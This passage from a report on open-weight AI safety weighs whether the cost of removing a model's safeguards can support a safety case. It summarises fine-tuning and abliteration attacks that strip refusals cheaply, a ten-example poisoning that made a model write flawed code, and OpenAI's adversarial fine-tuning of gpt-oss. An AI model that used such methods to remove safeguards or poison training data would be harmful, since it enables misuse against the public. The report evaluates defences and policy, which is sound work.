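which stays below 2.5 as long as $x$ is less than about 8%. Of the two searches compared earlier from even odds, the thorough one left $x$ at 5%, so the argument goes through. The weaker one left it at 29%, which makes the expected harm 6.5, and the argument fails. So a safety case can use a bound that nobody has proved, provided the developer can defend a figure for $x$. For defences that protect refusals, outsiders have found cheap attacks so regularly that a reasonable figure would be close to 1.

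A developer can also make a search look adequate by ruling attacks out of scope. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) studies models in which users can train most of the weights, while the provider freezes, encrypts or otherwise hardens a small part that matters for safety. It excludes attackers who delete, bypass, replace or separately retrain the protected part, on the grounds that such attacks require far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. That may be true, but it is the claim that most needs evidence in a safety case, because an attacker who can't succeed by ordinary fine-tuning will try the excluded methods next.

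### Who has the weights

The bound does different work depending on whether the developer still holds the weights, a thief has taken them, or anyone can download them.

A company that sells fine-tuning of a closed model has other protections. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications and technology policy, notes that such a company can screen the training data and add safety examples to it, and that these methods don't work reliably once the weights are widely available. The company can also test each altered copy before the customer uses it. Fine-tuning can remove the safety features of closed models too, as the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo showed, and an article in Tech Policy Press objects to singling out open models for this reason. But a company that notices can refuse the job or withdraw the copy.

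A small bound is useful here because the company can cap the number of steps and chooses the software and learning rate. Booster has done well under a 64-step limit. Some defences were designed for this setting, where, as Zloczower and colleagues note, the provider can control the later training as well as the released weights. The bound adds protection against training data that passes the screen, such as the ten harmless-looking examples that Qi and colleagues wrote. It is still a second line of defence, because testing the finished copy gives more direct evidence about that copy than any claim about copies in general.

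A thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's filters, monitoring or cap on steps. A bound could be more valuable here than for an open model, because the stolen model may be better than anything available for download. The thief would then have no equivalent substitute, and a safeguard that cost \$1 million to remove could add \$1 million to the thief's costs. But anyone able to steal the well-guarded weights of a leading model can probably also pay for fine-tuning and do it competently. For that attacker, a bound of a few dollars, or even a few hundred, adds nothing noticeable to the cost of the theft. The developer may not even know when the weights were stolen, so it can't tell how much longer the bound will hold. Preventing theft matters far more than the bound, and if the thief publishes the weights, the situation becomes the same as an open release.

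A developer most needs the bound for open-weight models because, according to the framework, safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release. The evidence for a bound is also weakest for these models. A claim that removing refusals costs at least a few dollars would not exclude anyone who means harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors.

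A bound on the cost of restoring missing knowledge is somewhat more promising, partly because the sharing problem may be less severe. Copies without refusals are popular because they are useful for many purposes. A copy with its virology knowledge restored would appeal to far fewer people, and a hosting site would have better grounds for removing it. A copy with filtered knowledge restored might therefore take longer to appear in public than one with refusals removed, although nobody seems to have measured this.

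### Is a small bound enough against accidents?

A small bound is often not enough, because benign fine-tuning jobs can be long. A hospital that trains on 10,000 discharge summaries for three passes, with eight summaries per step, takes 3,750 steps. If the developer claims that the model withstands any 500 steps of fine-tuning, the claim stops applying before the hospital finishes its first pass.

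The developer can more easily support a claim about how often customers' fine-tuning removes the model's refusals, because testers can sample the kinds of jobs customers run. Suppose the developer fine-tunes the model on 59 datasets drawn from those kinds of jobs, at realistic lengths, and refusals survive every time. If the true failure rate were 5% or more, the chance of that result would be at most $0.95^{59}$, or about 4.8%. The developer can then say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one job in 20 removes the refusals. Failed attacks can't support a minimum cost in this way, because the next attacker chooses a method instead of drawing one at random. The sampled claim depends on the sample resembling customers' jobs, so customers with unusual data should still run their own tests.

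Like fine-tuning, merging a model with another or compressing it can accidentally weaken its protections while its performance on tasks holds up, according to a joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). A test of ordinary performance won't reveal the loss. The same paper recommends first checking a cryptographic signature to confirm that the file is the one the developer published. This check protects a customer against other people's alterations more reliably than a modification-cost bound could, but it doesn't help with the customer's own alterations.

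An honest customer can also receive poisoned data. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear made an open-weight model write code with a serious security flaw by training it on ten poisoned examples, which took about an hour and cost under \$100. Ten bad examples could easily go unnoticed among a hospital's 10,000 summaries, and random sampling of ordinary customers' jobs would probably never include them. For this case the developer needs a bound against deliberate attack, stated in examples rather than steps, and it would have to exceed ten, which is a very small number.

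### Assuming the modification and measuring the result

A developer can modify its own model as an attacker would and measure how dangerous the result is, which avoids the question of cost. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b before releasing it. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, a good training system and a GPU budget of at least \$1 million, who could not afford to build a comparable model from scratch.

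First they removed the refusals with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the answers the trainer wants. Refusals of unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. They then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles and gave it a terminal and a browser.

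The biology training raised scores substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The released model scored 0 on one set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer, while the altered model exceeded the approximate expert score of 20%. It was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. The main comparison was with OpenAI's closed model o3, because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" category. In biology, that category means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. Altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. The two were about equal on average on tests by the nonprofit SecureBio.

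The cybersecurity training achieved little. The altered model completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints, and its small gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error. The original model had never refused these tasks, and Wallace and colleagues attribute many of the failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management. They tried three other ways to raise the scores, and none added more than four percentage points.

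They also compared gpt-oss with the open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most of the biology tests, an existing open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability, and write that the results contributed to the decision to release it. They did not fine-tune the other models, so the comparison probably understates their capabilities and makes gpt-oss look relatively more dangerous than it was.

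Both this method and a modification-cost bound depend on testers finding good attacks, but a missed attack usually does less damage to this method's conclusions. A model with a \$50,000 bound may turn out to be modifiable for \$40 using an attack the testers missed. In a worst-case study the testers have already removed the safeguards, so a missed method usually means that the model is somewhat more capable than they measured. The four-point gains from OpenAI's extra methods suggest that such errors may be modest, though Wallace and colleagues admit that their datasets were small and that additional pretraining on the filtered documents might have helped more.

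The study supports an inability argument covering every attacker up to the assumed budget, and a comparison with models already available. It does not support a weights-level claim about refusing, because the altered copies refused almost nothing. A developer could combine this approach with a modification-cost bound by reporting how capable the altered model becomes at \$100, \$10,000 and \$1 million. The bound would then be the budget at which capability crosses the tolerated level, and readers could see how quickly danger grows beyond it.

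METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR considered five of the urgent ones implemented and the sixth, to publish clear criteria for "High", only partly addressed. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds in advance but did not share them. An outsider can therefore check that the altered model scored below o3, but not whether o3 was the right cutoff. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources, such as a biotechnology company that retrained the model extensively and released its own version.

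The opinion piece in Transformer criticises OpenAI's approach for resting on a moving target and lacking external oversight. The oversight complaint is a little too strong, since METR and others did review the method, but OpenAI set the scope of the review and made the decision. The moving-target complaint is more convincing, because if each developer only has to show that its model is about as dangerous as the last one, many small increases in danger can add up to a large one. Wallace and colleagues make the same point and recommend weighing absolute risk as well.

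OpenAI's example has not become standard practice. Transformer reported that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open models released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one followed all four evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most followed none. Z.AI, a Chinese developer that co-wrote the risk management framework with Concordia AI, released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Vetted security partners tested it first, then Z.AI widened access, and it released the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. The framework calls worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before open release, but its description of GLM-5.3 doesn't mention whether Z.AI ran them.

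### Modification effort as a legal line

The European Commission's guidelines and California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, both use the size of a modification as a threshold. The Commission's threshold is a third of the original training compute. Under SB 1047, anyone who spent more than \$10 million fine-tuning a model covered by the bill would have taken on a developer's duties for the result. Below that amount, the original developer would have remained responsible for altered copies.

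The two lines are closer than they look. For a model trained with $10^{25}$ operations, the European line is about 3.1 million GPU-hours on the GPU assumed earlier, or about \$9 million. Volkov removed the refusals of a 70-billion-weight model for less than \$2.50 in GPU time, which is less than a three-millionth of that amount.

These thresholds determine who has to do the paperwork, test the model and respond to incidents. They don't imply that a smaller modification leaves the model safe, so a developer can't cite them as evidence of resistance. In Europe, the compute threshold is a proxy for a broader criterion. Under the framework, a modifier becomes a provider once the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing refusals could greatly alter the risk while using almost no compute, so compute is a poor proxy for the kind of change this report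 concerns. The framework also notes that nobody has settled who is responsible when people modify an open model for harmful purposes after its release.

SB 1047 would have given developers a reason to care about tamper resistance, because they would have stayed responsible for copies altered for less than \$10 million. But if a regulator had required models to withstand any attack below that price, the rule would in effect have banned open release of any model with dangerous abilities. The most resistant filtered model with published tests costs \$200 or less in compute to restore, which is at most 1/50,000 of that threshold.

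### Is a weak bound better than none?

People who defend tamper resistance rarely claim that it works alone. The opinion piece in Transformer lists it alongside better-prepared societies and common standards for release, and argues that it is far too early to dismiss tamper resistance. Casper and colleagues accept that such techniques can at most make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". A weak bound can help as one of several layers, provided the same attacker can't defeat the others too. The layers are fairly independent in a fine-tuning service, because an innocent-looking dataset that passes the screen still has to overcome the model's own resistance, and the fine-tuned model then has to pass a test. With open weights, users can switch off any filter, so the other layers have to be outside the model, such as checks by companies on orders for synthetic DNA.

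Another defence of weak bounds is that they give people time to prepare, but this reduces harm only if someone uses the time. If a bound holds for a year and the DNA companies improve their checks during that year, the eventual attacker faces a harder task. If nothing changes, the same harm arrives a year later. A developer who makes this argument should therefore name the preparation and who will carry it out. Staged release provides time more dependably because the developer chooses when to release the weights, whereas an outsider can invalidate a bound at any time by publishing a better attack. For example, GLM-5.3's security partners had early access regardless of how hard its refusals were to remove.

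Critics reply that these safeguards give no basis for trusting an open model's behaviour. Casper's talk reports that current defences fail after dozens of adversarial training steps. Homeland Security News Wire's *Guardrails Under Test* concludes that guardrails can probably be removed from all open-weight models, and a related article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point reports that abliterated models have almost none. The published attacks support the critics on refusals in open-weight models, and a developer who wrote "this model won't help with weapons" based on a bound of a few dollars would mislead readers. *Guardrails Under Test* still recommends that developers test resistance to abliteration before an open release. If a model fails, the developer should plan for altered copies from the first day and base the safety case on what those copies can do.
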